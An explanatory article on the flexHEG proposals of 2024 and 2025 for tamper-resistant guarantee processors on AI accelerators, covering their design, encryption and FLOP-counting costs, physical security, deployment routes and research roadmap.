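# The FlexHEG interim report of 2024 and the three-part series that followed

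## What the reports are and how they were published

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposed security system for the chips that train and run AI models. The system would let a chip's owner prove to outsiders how the chip has been used, and could also make the chip follow rules that several parties have agreed on. A short memo and a longer interim report made the proposal public in August 2024. A three-part series followed in 2025 and changed several of the interim report's conclusions.

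The proposal addresses a problem of trust between states. Suppose two rivals each think that very large AI training runs have become dangerous, and each would accept a limit as long as the other kept to it. Neither can see what the other's data centres are computing, and neither wants to show its own, since the models inside are commercial secrets and perhaps military ones. An arbitrator could inspect both sides and report back, but it is hard to find one that both would let in. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, propose building a substitute for this arbitrator into the hardware. The companion *Memo* (2024) gives a second reason for using hardware. Law mostly works by punishing violations afterwards, and after an AI catastrophe punishment may come too late to matter. *Memo* therefore calls for assurance in advance that no player has the technical means to break the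 rules alone.

AI accelerators are chips, such as data-centre GPUs, that specialise in the calculations behind training and running AI models. They are easier to keep track of than AI software, which anyone can copy and which leaves few physical traces. Developers need huge quantities of accelerators to train a frontier model, and only a handful of companies can make them. Petrie and colleagues therefore call accelerators "a natural node" for governance.

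In the basic design, a protective casing holds each accelerator and a much smaller "guarantee processor" (called the "secure processor" in the interim report). The guarantee processor can access the data and instructions entering and leaving the accelerator, sign statements about them, and block traffic that would break a rule. If someone cuts into the casing, the device wipes its secrets and permanently disables the chip. The design is called "flexible" because the rules are in firmware, the device's low-level software, which can be updated. An update takes effect only if a quorum of authorised parties, k out of n, has signed it. The whole design would be open source, so that a suspicious government could search it for back doors.

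A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic, and the total number of FLOP in a training run is a rough measure of a model's scale. Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its state or what it has run. Confidential computing is an existing commercial technology that prevents a machine's operator from reading data even while a processor is working on it, and it usually includes attestation. Petrie and colleagues describe flexHEGs as an improved and extended form of confidential computing. Nvidia's H100, a leading accelerator when they wrote, already had encryption hardware for single-chip confidential computing.

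### One report in 2024, three in 2025

The *Memo* (version 1.2) is dated August 2024 and names no authors. It is a few pages long and reads like a pitch. It sets two conditions meant to distinguish flexHEGs from other proposals for governing AI chips: nobody can bypass the check without permanently ruining the device, and decision-makers can change the rules without new hardware. It grades the components by technology readiness level, a standard scale from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (proven in use). The grades run from 2 to 6, and the target is 7 or above. The *Memo* invites funders to reuse its text in their own funding calls, and teams to send a page or two about what they would build.

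In its *Application Announcement* (2024), the Survival and Flourishing Fund opened a grant round for flexHEG research and asked applicants to read at least the memo, and ideally the interim report. Its grant page, *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), lists the funders as Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson.

James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David "davidad" Dalrymple wrote the interim report, which is dated 23 August 2024. The title page lists Aarne at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and Ammann and Dalrymple at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. It lists no affiliation for Petrie. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio hosts both the memo and the interim report on his personal website.

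The original concept is Dalrymple's, as Part I of the later series acknowledges. Dalrymple (2025), in the February talk *flexHEG*, defined the term as a set of requirements that a device either meets or fails. The definition divides control between the chip's owner and the governing authority. The owner controls confidentiality (nobody else can read the owner's data) and integrity (nobody else can alter it), and should be able to trust the device to protect both regardless of later firmware updates. The authority may limit availability (the ability to run a computation at all) by ruling out some computations, provided that it discloses the policy. Dalrymple wants such policies to be updatable perhaps every ten minutes, so that they could be used in an emergency. The interim report gives the example of an update every three months, with an adjustable interval.

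ARIA commissioned the three-part series that followed, which is dated April 2025. Part I is the overview, Part II covers technical options, and Part III covers international security. Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* as the "third and final part of our exploration". Its page headers link to copies of the first two parts on the project's website. The series appeared on the preprint server arXiv in June 2025. Petrie submitted Part III there on 18 June under a different title, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025).

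The interim report was published in 2024 as a single document. The three-part series followed in 2025, and Part I refers to the 2024 document as "our interim report". Whole passages of the interim report reappear almost unchanged in the series, including the account of how a chip would receive licences and updates, so a quotation alone may not show which year it comes from. The conclusions are less consistent between the two.

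ARIA commissioned and paid for the series, and two of the interim report's four authors worked there, including Dalrymple, who originated the idea. The series is therefore further work on a proposal by its own proponents, not an outside review. Even so, an appendix to Part I judges key aspects of Dalrymple's original vision infeasible, at least for early devices.

### How each document is built

The interim report is a single 34-page document for all kinds of reader. After an introduction and a sketch of policy uses, it lists eighteen technical objectives. Ten are properties the system must have, such as a trustworthy clock and resistance to physical tampering. Eight are constraints that would make it acceptable to data centre operators, such as keeping the chips cool, limiting the increase in price and fitting the casing in a rack. Petrie and colleagues then propose a design with six components,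 assess it against all eighteen objectives, and finish with eleven research questions.

The simplest of the possible guarantees in Appendix A is a cap on cluster size. By default, chips would exchange data too slowly for most jobs that need more than one accelerator. An owner who wanted a small cluster would name a set of chips. The guarantee processors would check that they all held the same membership list and that the set's combined speed stayed below a threshold, then open fast links only within the set. Clusters below the threshold could be exempt from every other rule.

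The same appendix describes a more elaborate guarantee, an evaluation in which the developer never sees the test and the evaluator never sees the model. The evaluator encrypts the test so that only the guarantee processor can decrypt it, and the developer does the same with the model. Both inspect the processor's program beforehand to confirm that it will release only the result, such as a pass or a fail. This prevents the developer from training the model to the test and the evaluator from copying the weights.

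In Appendix B, on privacy and misuse, Petrie and colleagues concede that governments could use flexHEGs to make mass surveillance and control more efficient. They reply that the mechanisms belong in data-centre accelerators, not personal devices, and that a determined government could get much the same result by letting only licensed cloud companies buy powerful chips and ordering those companies to monitor their customers. The second reply is only partly convincing, because governments do more of something when it becomes easier. Their proposed safeguards are a better answer. No government could change the rules without the quorum, and owners could keep a permanent right to fall back on a minimal ruleset, perhaps only the cluster cap.

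The other worry in Appendix B is that a second processor with deep access to the accelerator gives attackers a new target. The proposed answer is a very simple, open design that never "phones home", so operators could keep the machines off any network and carry updates in by hand.

The 2025 series covers these matters at greater length, with separate parts for different readers. Part I introduces the subject to newcomers. It explains the concept, sketches how adoption might proceed from commercial security products to international use, sets out the limitations, and makes recommendations for research and policy. Its appendices discuss Dalrymple's original vision and list many possible mechanisms. Part II is for engineers and their potential funders. It compares the places in a server where a guarantee processor could go and the data it could collect in each, and ends with a work programme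 that gives the deliverables, required skills and estimated staff time for each project.

Part III is for policymakers. Aarne and Petrie first ask what, apart from the technology, would have to be in place before states could trust flexHEGs. They then discuss particular security problems and assess whether a comprehensive agreement on frontier AI could work. They use "international governance" broadly, including informal and unilateral action. Appendices cover the mechanics of shared rulesets and a game-theoretic model of whether an agreement would hold. They recommend reading parts of Part I first, and a reader short of time can skip Part III, since two sections of Part I essentially summarise it.

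### Seven example policies

Both 2024 documents contain the same list of things that flexHEGs might make possible:

- a limit on the total FLOP in a training run
- a limit on the size of the training dataset
- proof that a developer did not use certain types of training data, without disclosure of the data
- proof, on the same terms, that a developer did or did not use certain model architectures or training methods
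- a requirement to hold an unexpired licence for computations in a certain size range
- a requirement to build standardised evaluations into any sufficiently large training run
- a requirement to encrypt a model's weights (the numbers that it learns in training), so that they work only on other flexHEG chips

Petrie and colleagues offer these policies as illustrations and leave the choice of rules to whoever would govern the chips. The first item shows most clearly how the mechanism would work. Training is spread across thousands of accelerators, which pass intermediate results to one another. Each guarantee processor would count the operations used to produce a result and attach a signed "receipt" with the count. The next processor would add its own operations to the count and pass the receipt on. Someone could then trace the receipts back to the random numbers from which training began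 and add up the FLOP used to train the finished model.

The processors could then reduce a full account of the training, first to "the model with this hash took X FLOP", where a hash is a short digital fingerprint, and then to "the model with this hash took fewer than Y FLOP". A regulator checking the limit would learn only whether the developer kept to it. To enforce the limit as well, a processor would block any step that merged intermediate results whose combined FLOP count exceeded it.

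Petrie and colleagues point out a loophole in this. A developer could do a lot of computing elsewhere and bring in the results as supposed training data, with no receipt attached. They think verifiable records of the data, open to later inspection, would probably close the loophole.

A developer who only has to prove compliance can arrange the work so that the proof is easy to produce. Enforcement on the chip instead requires the regulator to write in advance a program that can judge any workload anyone might run. The owner then does not have to report anything, and the rule binds even people who do not fear punishment. Some items on the list are also easier to automate than others. Counting operations is routine, but "certain types of training data" needs a definition precise enough for a small processor to apply.

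### The prototype

With the interim report, Petrie and colleagues announced an effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts, using only open-source hardware and software, for less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. They did not expect the device to meet all their security requirements, but intended it to give other researchers something to improve on and to make conversations with interest groups less abstract.

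Dalrymple said in his talk that the original design put the guarantee processor on a separate chip because the team meant to demonstrate the idea with a current Nvidia processor. Future accelerators could carry both on one piece of silicon. The interim report gives other reasons for a separate chip, chiefly that outsiders would find it easier to audit.

It is only partly clear what became of the prototype. The fullest account, a forecasting essay from around the start of 2026 called *Can Hardware Save Us from Software*, mentions a successful demonstration of an early flexHEG prototype in November 2024 and about $4 million for flexHEG projects that month from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. The aggregator Longterm Wiki also lists a 2024 grant of $500,000 to a company called Saturn Data for flexHEG prototyping. Part II briefly mentions an existing prototype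 that takes high-resolution power measurements. These prototypes may all be the same device, or later versions of the $5,000 one, but the accounts don't provide enough detail to tell.

According to the essay, work then stalled, and no flexHEG projects were active when it was written. Its author attributes this to money, since secure hardware is expensive to develop and brings in little revenue. This account comes from one secondary source, though its author consulted Evan Miyazono, whom Petrie and colleagues thank in their acknowledgements. The memo's writers had hoped to show "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025, given a consolidated research effort.

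## The proposed hardware and whether it could be made secure

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), Part II of the series, describes a secure enclosure, a sealed casing around an accelerator and its memory. Inside it, a component called the interlock sits on the accelerator's data path. When another accelerator in a large training run sends intermediate results, they arrive encrypted. The interlock decrypts them, checks that they came unaltered from an approved device, and holds them briefly in a buffer that the guarantee processor can read. After the accelerator does its arithmetic, the interlock encrypts the output for the next device and attaches a record of the computation that produced it. The guarantee processor can later sign statements based on these records.

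All data entering or leaving the accelerator has to pass through the interlock. A single accelerator just multiplies matrices, and the purpose of a distributed job can be seen only in the traffic between accelerators. Because the guarantee processor has access to this traffic, it depends much less on the accelerator's own reports, so the accelerator can remain a closed, proprietary product. The guarantee processor can also enforce rules without causing damage, by no longer passing data on.

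The drawback is that the interlock has to keep up with the traffic. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 GB per second with its own memory, 900 GB over NVLink (Nvidia's fast link between neighbouring GPUs) and 128 GB over PCIe, which leads to the wider network. An interlock in the network card would have the least traffic to keep up with. But it would miss traffic that stays on NVLink unless it also read the accelerator's memory directly, which Petrie and Aarne think is probably possible.

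Before a job starts, the devices form an encrypted cluster. The operator declares which devices will send data to which. Each guarantee processor gets its recipients' public keys, either from a local table or by requesting approval from an outside authority. It then generates a random session key, encrypts a copy for each recipient, and uses that key to encrypt everything it sends. A chip outside the declared cluster gets no key, so it cannot read the traffic.

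Each sender uses one key for all its recipients because AI workloads often send the same data to many chips. But an attacker who compromises one device gets the keys of every device that sends to it. To partly guard against forged messages, Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a digest of their past traffic with their own private keys.

### Why a separate, open-source processor

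The guarantee processor needs a reliable clock, a source of random numbers, and cryptographic hardware that does not leak its keys through timing or power use. It also has to be fast enough to check the accelerator's work. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell chip, the Nvidia generation after the H100. Blackwell chips have 192 identical computing blocks, so the processor could repeat the work of one block. By recomputing randomly chosen results, it could detect when the accelerator was not performing the computations its operator had declared.

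The interim report argues for a separate chip mainly because it would be easier to trust. A government that had no part in designing an accelerator would struggle to audit a security block inside it. A small chip with open designs and plain access to the communication channels is much easier to examine. It could also work with several makes of accelerator and would interfere less with their design.

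Auditors would scan randomly selected chips and compare them with the published design, because the factory might not have followed it. Another option is to run the same instructions on three processors from different manufacturers and use the result that most of them produce. If a back door changed one processor's result, the other two would override it, although the extra processors also give a saboteur more hardware to tamper with.

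The disadvantage of putting the guarantee processor on a separate chip is that someone could divert accelerators from the supply chain before the processor is installed. Petrie and colleagues suggest pairing the two cryptographically, so that the accelerator will not run without the processor. Putting both on one chip would make diversion harder and protect the signals between them. By 2025 Petrie and Aarne were treating the separate chip as one option among several. They still demanded openness, and proposed publishing the design of the guarantee block even where the rest of the accelerator stays secret.

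### What encryption would cost

The reports propose AES-GCM, a standard method in which AES encrypts the data and GCM adds a tag that exposes any alteration. Specialised hardware can do most of the AES work before the data arrives, so the delay can be close to zero. The computation still requires hardware, and the interim report and the later series both estimate how much of an H100 it would use.

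The interim report covers AES alone, without the GCM tag, for all NVLink traffic. At 60 operations per byte, the sum is:

900 × 10⁹ bytes per second × 60 = 5.4 × 10¹³ operations per second

An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second, so encryption would use 2.7% of its capacity. Petrie and colleagues credit the figure of 60 to Wikipedia and Claude, an AI model.

Petrie and Aarne derive their own figure. AES with a 256-bit key applies about 14 rounds of 4 operations, which they round to 50 per byte, and GCM adds about half as much again. At 75 operations per byte, the results are:

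| Traffic | Bandwidth | Operations per second | Share of an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 6.75 × 10¹³ | about 3% |
| Memory | 3,000 GB/s | 2.25 × 10¹⁴ | about 11% |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 9.6 × 10¹² | about 0.5% |

The PCIe formula printed in Part II mistakenly repeats the memory bandwidth. Using that figure would give 11%, while the stated result of 0.5% follows from the 128 GB/s that Petrie and Aarne give elsewhere. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated circuits might do better.

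Measurements on newer chips suggest that lost bandwidth and added delay matter too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tested encrypted NVLink on four B200s. Direct transfers lost 11–18% of their bandwidth, and small writes from one GPU to another took about four times as long to arrive. For all-reduce, the operation that combines results from every GPU, the paper reports a 10% loss, but its own figures (185 GB/s falling to 156) give about 16%. The 3% is a share of computing power, so these results don't contradict it. The slowdown of a real job depends on how much of its time it spends on communication. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that operators would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level support.

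In 2024 it was an open question whether encrypting all the traffic between chips would be too expensive. Nvidia has since decided that customers will pay for it. At the CES trade show in 2026, it announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs that, according to VentureBeat, encrypts all its internal connections, including NVLink. Nvidia describes this as confidential computing across the whole rack. The encryption is no longer speculative, but a flexHEG would also need an auditable guarantee processor that controls the keys.

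### Counting FLOP across many accelerators

The receipts described in the interim report need a method of adding up that works when thousands of chips pass results back and forth. Petrie and Aarne supply one in Part II. They assume that each interlock can tell how many FLOP its own accelerator has performed, whether from performance counters, from the instructions it ran or from its power use. The method then has four steps:

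1. The operator switches every accelerator off and on again, which erases any data left in memory.
2. Each interlock generates a new session ID for itself and sets its FLOP count to zero.
3. When an interlock sends data to another accelerator, it puts its entire log in front of the data.
4. The receiving interlock reads that log, adds any sources missing from its own, and keeps the higher count for each source.

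The total for any result is the sum of the counts in its log. It includes all computation that could have influenced the result, with a few exceptions, such as failed attempts that no chip passed on.

The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. The true total is 3,000. With a single running counter, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, B returns a log reading "A: 2,000, B: 1,000". A already has its own 2,000 recorded, so it adds only B's 1,000.

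Each log entry needs 16 bytes for the session ID and 12 for the count, so a log with a million sources takes up about 30 MB. Petrie and Aarne consider this insignificant compared with the gigabytes that accelerators usually exchange. The log would still be much larger than a small message, and some workloads send many small messages. They suggest that intermediate nodes could summarise groups of counts if necessary.

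The log alone does not close the loophole noted in the interim report, where results computed elsewhere enter as training data. Petrie and Aarne propose recording a hash of all incoming data and requiring an auditor to confirm that the matching data is human-generated. That would work for a library of books, but training data written by other AI models takes computation to produce, and the proposal gives no rule for how much of that computation to count.

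Their alternative is to delay outside data. If each run has to stop at 10²⁶ FLOP and outside data must be three months old before it can enter, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP by restarting from saved results would take about ten restarts and at least 30 months. A delay of a few seconds might be enough to hinder clusters that secretly work in parallel. Small amounts of unexplained data could enter without delay, as long as the log recorded the total.

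Petrie and colleagues point out another gap, which involves mixture-of-experts systems, where several networks each handle some of the inputs. If the networks barely communicate, each could pass for a separate, smaller model. This concern applies more to networks trained separately than to mixture-of-experts models that span many GPUs. According to the Blackwell benchmark, models of the latter kind exchange enough data that slow small writes hurt their performance.

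### The enclosure and the tamper response

All of this fails if the chip's owner can open the casing and rewire the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines the relevant terms. An inspector can quickly and cheaply see that someone has attacked a tamper-evident device. A tamper-respondent device (Petrie and Aarne write "tamper-responsive") reacts to the attack, for instance by deleting its keys. A device is tamper-proof only if no relevant attacker has the ability or budget to defeat its protection. The flexHEG reports often call the proposed enclosure tamper-proof, but by this definition that is a goal.

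A tamper-responsive enclosure has a fine conductor running through its walls, and a circuit measures the conductor's resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone cuts or drills into the wall. Other sensors detect radiation, laser light, and sudden changes in voltage or temperature. A battery keeps the sensors working when the machine is unplugged, and in the interim report's design, the tamper response triggers if battery power is lost too.

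A physically unclonable function avoids the need for a battery. The device derives a secret key from tiny manufacturing irregularities in the enclosure, so damaging the enclosure destroys the key. Deriving the key may take seconds, though, while active sensors can react in around a millisecond. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using both, with a circuit that first reads the key and then switches to monitoring the enclosure walls.

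Erasing secrets protects the owner's data and prevents anyone from forging signed statements, but the accelerator still works, possibly without its rules. To enforce rules, the device also has to disable the accelerator permanently. One way is to spread thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny switches that close permanently when they receive a high voltage, through a chip designed to stop working once they close. Manufacturers would have to add antifuses at the design stage, but they could fit existing products with capacitors that burn out critical circuits.

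The interim report's design included permanent disablement as standard. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), Part I of the series, makes it optional. It also keeps the tamper circuits entirely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger them remotely. Otherwise, a hacker might be able to destroy a whole data centre's chips at once.

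AI chips also get very hot. Petrie and colleagues calculate what would happen if a 700-watt chip with an area of 820 mm² had to lose its heat through two centimetres of solid copper. The temperature difference across the copper is the power times the thickness, divided by the area times copper's conductivity:

700 × 0.02 ÷ (820 × 10⁻⁶ × 401) ≈ 42 °C

With the outside at 20 °C, the chip would be at about 62 °C, which is manageable. But a B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the newest racks rely on liquid cooling. One option is a closed loop of liquid inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop at the wall.

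Larger enclosures are easier to fit around existing equipment, but they make repairs harder. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware problems. If one enclosure held a whole rack, technicians would often need to open it, unless it had spare accelerators to take over from failed ones. A successful attacker would also compromise dozens of chips instead of one, and a false alarm rate that is tolerable for one chip may not be for thousands.

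### Could a state break in?

The 2024 interim report and Part I of the 2025 series both say the authors are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", a claim broad enough to cover many designs, but their caveats differ. The interim report says that research still has to establish whether the device can be secure enough without hurting price and performance too much. Part I warns that early versions may have to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be.

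Their view of physical attack became clearly more pessimistic. In 2024 they considered it unclear whether nation-states could defeat the best secure enclosures. In 2025 Petrie and Aarne write that states "can likely compromise" them, at a cost per device that is difficult to estimate. They cite no new test or successful attack to explain the change, so it is best read as a revised judgement after more time spent on the problem. Elsewhere in Part II they still call it unclear how well the best commercial devices would resist a state. Those devices, from IBM and Private Machines, hold the highest rating under FIPS 140, a certification for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken them, although an older IBM model has been broken.

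O'Gara and colleagues, who include Petrie, report that nobody has extensively tested existing protections on high-performance AI hardware. Much of the research concerns smart cards and other low-power devices. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of verification methods, rates the feasibility of tamper-proof chips as medium.

Dalrymple is more hopeful, though he too thinks that securing hardware against physical attack is "less clearly possible" than writing software without exploitable bugs. He argues that every device has a surface, and that designers should be able to list every way information or tools could cross it, then sense or block each one. That may be true in principle, but it is hard to show that such a list is complete.

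Commercial security has mostly avoided the problem of physical attack. Confidential computing relies on trusted execution environments, processor features that isolate a program from the rest of the machine. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the trend has been to give up resistance to physical attack in return for very low overhead, so users must trust whoever runs the site. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, excludes physical attacks from its threat model, as does *PAL∗M* (2026), a scheme for proving facts about AI models using H100s. In 2025, researchers disclosed practical physical attacks on these environments (*TEE Anchor*, 2026).

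*TEE Anchor* adds that machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack. This reassures a treaty partner much less than a cloud customer, because the guards may work for the state whose compliance is in doubt. The flexHEG enclosure is meant to protect the hardware even when the guards can't be trusted, but the market has so far had little reason to provide such protection. That could change if AI developers come to fear theft by states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) tells buyers to require tamper protection, attestation and encrypted connections in AI accelerators, and to ask for them before the chip's design is final.

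Part of Dalrymple's original vision had problems that a stronger casing would not solve. He wanted the device to check every rule by itself, without reporting to anyone. Part I objects that a chip cannot detect malicious intent, and that nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for an automatic check. He also wanted to make some kinds of future update impossible. That would require a formal language for rules, exact definitions of terms such as "backdoor", and a bottom layer of firmware that was correct from the start, since nobody could ever change it. Nobody could justify complete trust in a device that had never been widely used, so early versions would need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors would need a register of who owns the chips and where they are.

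Inspections also affect how much the 2025 verdict matters. Defeating the enclosures on N devices costs roughly F + Nc, where F is the one-off cost of working out how to defeat an enclosure and c is the cost of doing it to each device. A spy who wants to copy a model's weights may need only one device, so even a high c offers little protection. A state that wants to escape a limit on training may need thousands or millions, so c, which Petrie and Aarne cannot estimate, largely determines whether the attack is worthwhile.

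A tamper-evident enclosure could be enough for verification. To cheat while appearing to comply, a state would have to open many devices without leaving a visible trace on any of them, and without inspectors or whistleblowers noticing. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that Cold War seals can apparently be broken, but doubt that anyone could break them across much of a data centre undetected.

Enforcement has to work even after a state has stopped caring whether it is caught. At that point evidence of tampering is useless, and security depends entirely on the tamper response. The state could openly assign thousands of experts to defeat the devices, and once they had a reliable method, they could repeat it across the whole fleet. If states can likely defeat today's best enclosures, this weakens enforcement more than any other use. The development plan in Part II therefore begins with a tamper-evident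 enclosure.

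## Development time, cost and open research problems

The interim report is vague about timing. Petrie and colleagues expected research and development to take "several years". They also listed manufacture at scale within two to four years, ideally sooner, as a design constraint rather than a forecast. They thought this was achievable because companies already make similar parts. Standard processes can produce a secure processor and antifuses, and secure enclosures have been on sale for decades. That argument doesn't cover the time needed to fit these parts around a hot, fast AI chip.

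In Part II, Petrie and Aarne set a target of large-scale deployment by 2027. Companies plan to build huge data centres between 2025 and 2030, and AI developers may still be using the hardware in them after 2030. A device that arrives too late would miss much of the hardware it was meant to govern.

### Four routes to deployment

Software is the fastest route. It would run in a trusted execution environment on the CPUs that manage the accelerators. The environment would sign a record of the code and data loaded for training, which an auditor could compare with the developer's logs. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on such records in 2025. But a developer can always run different software, so this route allows verification but not enforcement. It is also probably insecure against a sophisticated attacker with physical access. Petrie and Aarne think it may be enough for domestic regulation,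 where a major effort to defeat the checks would be hard to hide. Between states, it could serve as an interim measure while better hardware is developed. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that the literature often presents hardware as robust but slow to arrive.

Firmware is also quick to distribute and harder to replace than ordinary software. Chips with secure boot run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Nvidia GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processors that might run the guarantee logic. New firmware could make a chip stop working unless it regularly received a licence, and a regulator could issue licences only to owners who had shown evidence of compliance.

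This route depends on the manufacturer's help, and outsiders would struggle to audit firmware on a proprietary chip. In a well-known physical attack, the attacker installs altered firmware, then disturbs the supply voltage just as the chip checks the signature, so that the check wrongly passes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore requires secure boot that nobody can discreetly disable, with random inspections unless the chip is also tamper-proof.

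Retrofitting means adding a separate guarantee processor to finished machines. Petrie and Aarne prefer to put it in the network card, which is on the data path. Amazon already uses its own network cards in Nvidia's racks. A server's management module would be easier to replace, but it is off the data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings. Added hardware is easier to disconnect than circuits inside the chip, and someone has to guard its supply chain until installation. But a retrofit could cover existing chips, including those in countries that cannot buy Nvidia's newest models.

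Integrated hardware, with the guarantee processor built into the accelerator, offers the best security and access to data. It is also the slowest route. It needs substantial help from the manufacturer and does nothing for chips already in use. Two delays add up:

- changing all the leading chip designs: 1 to 4 years
- waiting until older chips are no longer useful for frontier development: 2.7 to 3.9 years
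- total: 3.7 to 7.9 years

The first range is a rough estimate because Nvidia does not publish its design schedules. Some sources say a major change takes three years. The second range comes from the research institute Epoch AI, which tracks how much of Nvidia's installed computing power belongs to each generation of chips. This range assumes that total keeps growing at its recent rate. If growth slows, older chips will remain useful for longer.

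The total starts from the day a manufacturer actively begins work. If one had begun in April 2025, the date on Part II, the process would have finished between the end of 2028 and early 2033. The first modified chips could have shipped sooner, but a limit that applies only to new chips leaves a rival free to train on old ones. By Part II's estimate, therefore, integrated hardware could not have replaced other chips by 2027.

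Petrie and Aarne give a shorter estimate of two to four years for firmware or retrofitted hardware, if integration proves straightforward. Work started in April 2025 would then finish between spring 2027 and spring 2029. Meeting the 2027 goal would have required easy integration, completion in about two years, and a funded team ready to start immediately.

### The roadmap and its cost

Part II ends with a plan for an outside organisation to develop a working flexHEG for $10 million to $100 million. The plan combines a tamper-evident enclosure, an interlock in the network card and automated checks. It has four projects:

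| Project | Main results | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | A tested design that data centres could use within 1–3 years | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor | An analysis of existing network cards | 2–4 |
| | An open-source processor design | 10–40 |
| Accurate compute graph | A language for describing workloads, methods for checking the descriptions, and translation tools | about 24 |
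| Automated checking | Algorithms for basic guarantees | 4 |
| | Algorithms for harder guarantees | 10 or more |

Petrie and Aarne give no total, but their figures add up to roughly 52 to 92 person-years before integration. The total could be higher because their estimate for the work on harder guarantees has no upper limit. At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, staff would cost about $16 million to $28 million. Chip manufacturing, test equipment and integration would cost extra. On that assumption, $10 million would pay for a good start but not the whole plan.

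Each project builds on the ones before it, but much of the work could happen in parallel. Researchers could begin writing automated checks for the compute graphs that PyTorch, a standard AI programming library, already produces.

The enclosure project is small because it would mostly adapt existing seals, locks and cameras. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a similar estimate of one to five years for tamper-evident chips and rates their feasibility as high. Petrie and Aarne give stronger tamper resistance a lower priority, partly because they expect companies to develop it anyway to protect model weights. That expectation looks optimistic so far, since commercial products still mostly don't protect against physical attacks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also warns that hardware security features take years to develop.

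Petrie and Aarne consider integration with modern hardware the main uncertainty. They recommend finding out how often technicians have to service accelerators, and exactly when the chips execute instructions and change their memory. If integration proves difficult, deployment will have to wait for the chip designers, and the longer estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years will apply.

### Logging the compute graph

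A compute graph is a record of the operations and data transfers that produced a result. Petrie and Aarne think the most significant breakthrough the project could aim for would be logging this graph as the computation runs and checking the log automatically.

With an accurate compute graph, the device could check the exact operations and reveal only whether the developer had followed the rule. The alternatives have serious drawbacks. Human auditors could read detailed logs, but this takes skilled engineers a lot of time and may expose the developer's secrets. A classifier could infer the type of workload from power use and network traffic, but a developer could keep adjusting a forbidden workload until it passed. Regulators could require a restricted programming framework, but this would limit what developers could build.

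Developers can't always declare the whole graph in advance. In a mixture-of-experts model, the path through the graph depends on the data, so it is unknown until the model runs. There is also a general mathematical limit on predicting what a program will do from its code. A dynamic log avoids both problems because it needs to describe only the operations that the accelerator performed.

The accelerator or its CPU would declare each operation, for example that it had multiplied two blocks of memory and stored the result in a third. The guarantee processor's random recomputation would easily reveal a completely different operation, because most of the numbers would probably be wrong. Small changes are harder to detect. If the processor checks one number in 192, roughly the capacity that Petrie and Aarne suggest, the chance of missing all of *m* altered numbers is:

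(191/192)^*m*

A cheater's chance of escaping detection is 99.5% with one altered number but only about 0.5% with 1,000. The calculation assumes that the cheater cannot predict which numbers the processor will check, and that the processor can see the accelerator's real memory. A network card reads that memory over a PCIe connection, and a sophisticated attacker may be able to falsify what the card reads. One question for the compute-graph project is how hard it would be to fake the overall graph if the memory readings were false but the network traffic was genuine.

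The size of the log is another difficulty. A kernel is a small program that runs on an accelerator. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each accelerator runs about 10 kernels per second and that describing each one takes 1 KB:

10 × 1 KB = 10 KB per second for each accelerator

10 KB × 100,000 accelerators = 1 GB per second

Each device could easily store its own share of the log, which is less than 1 GB per day, but not the whole log, which would grow by about 86 TB per day with 100,000 accelerators. With a million accelerators, the log would grow by 10 GB per second, faster than a solid-state drive can write. These estimates may be too low, because real workloads can run kernels much more often. At 1,000 kernels per second, the log for 100,000 accelerators would grow by 100 GB per second.

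The guarantee processors would therefore have to analyse the graph together, each summarising its own part. This is fairly easy for FLOP counting, since a short list of totals is enough. It is much less clear how to summarise evidence on whether a developer used reinforcement learning or ran the required evaluations properly.

### The eleven research questions

The interim report ends with eleven research questions, and the 2025 roadmap takes up most of them:

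| Subject | Questions in the interim report | Where the 2025 roadmap covers them |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure | What design suits future cooling and connections? How secure are the best enclosures, and how can anyone test new ones? | Enclosure project, for tamper-evident designs |
| Disablement | What circuit or other mechanism should disable the chip? | No project |
| Processor | Which processor design is best? Should it share a chip with the accelerator? | Guarantee processor project |
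| Trust | How can outsiders rule out back doors? How far can the system trust the accelerator? | Guarantee processor and compute-graph projects |
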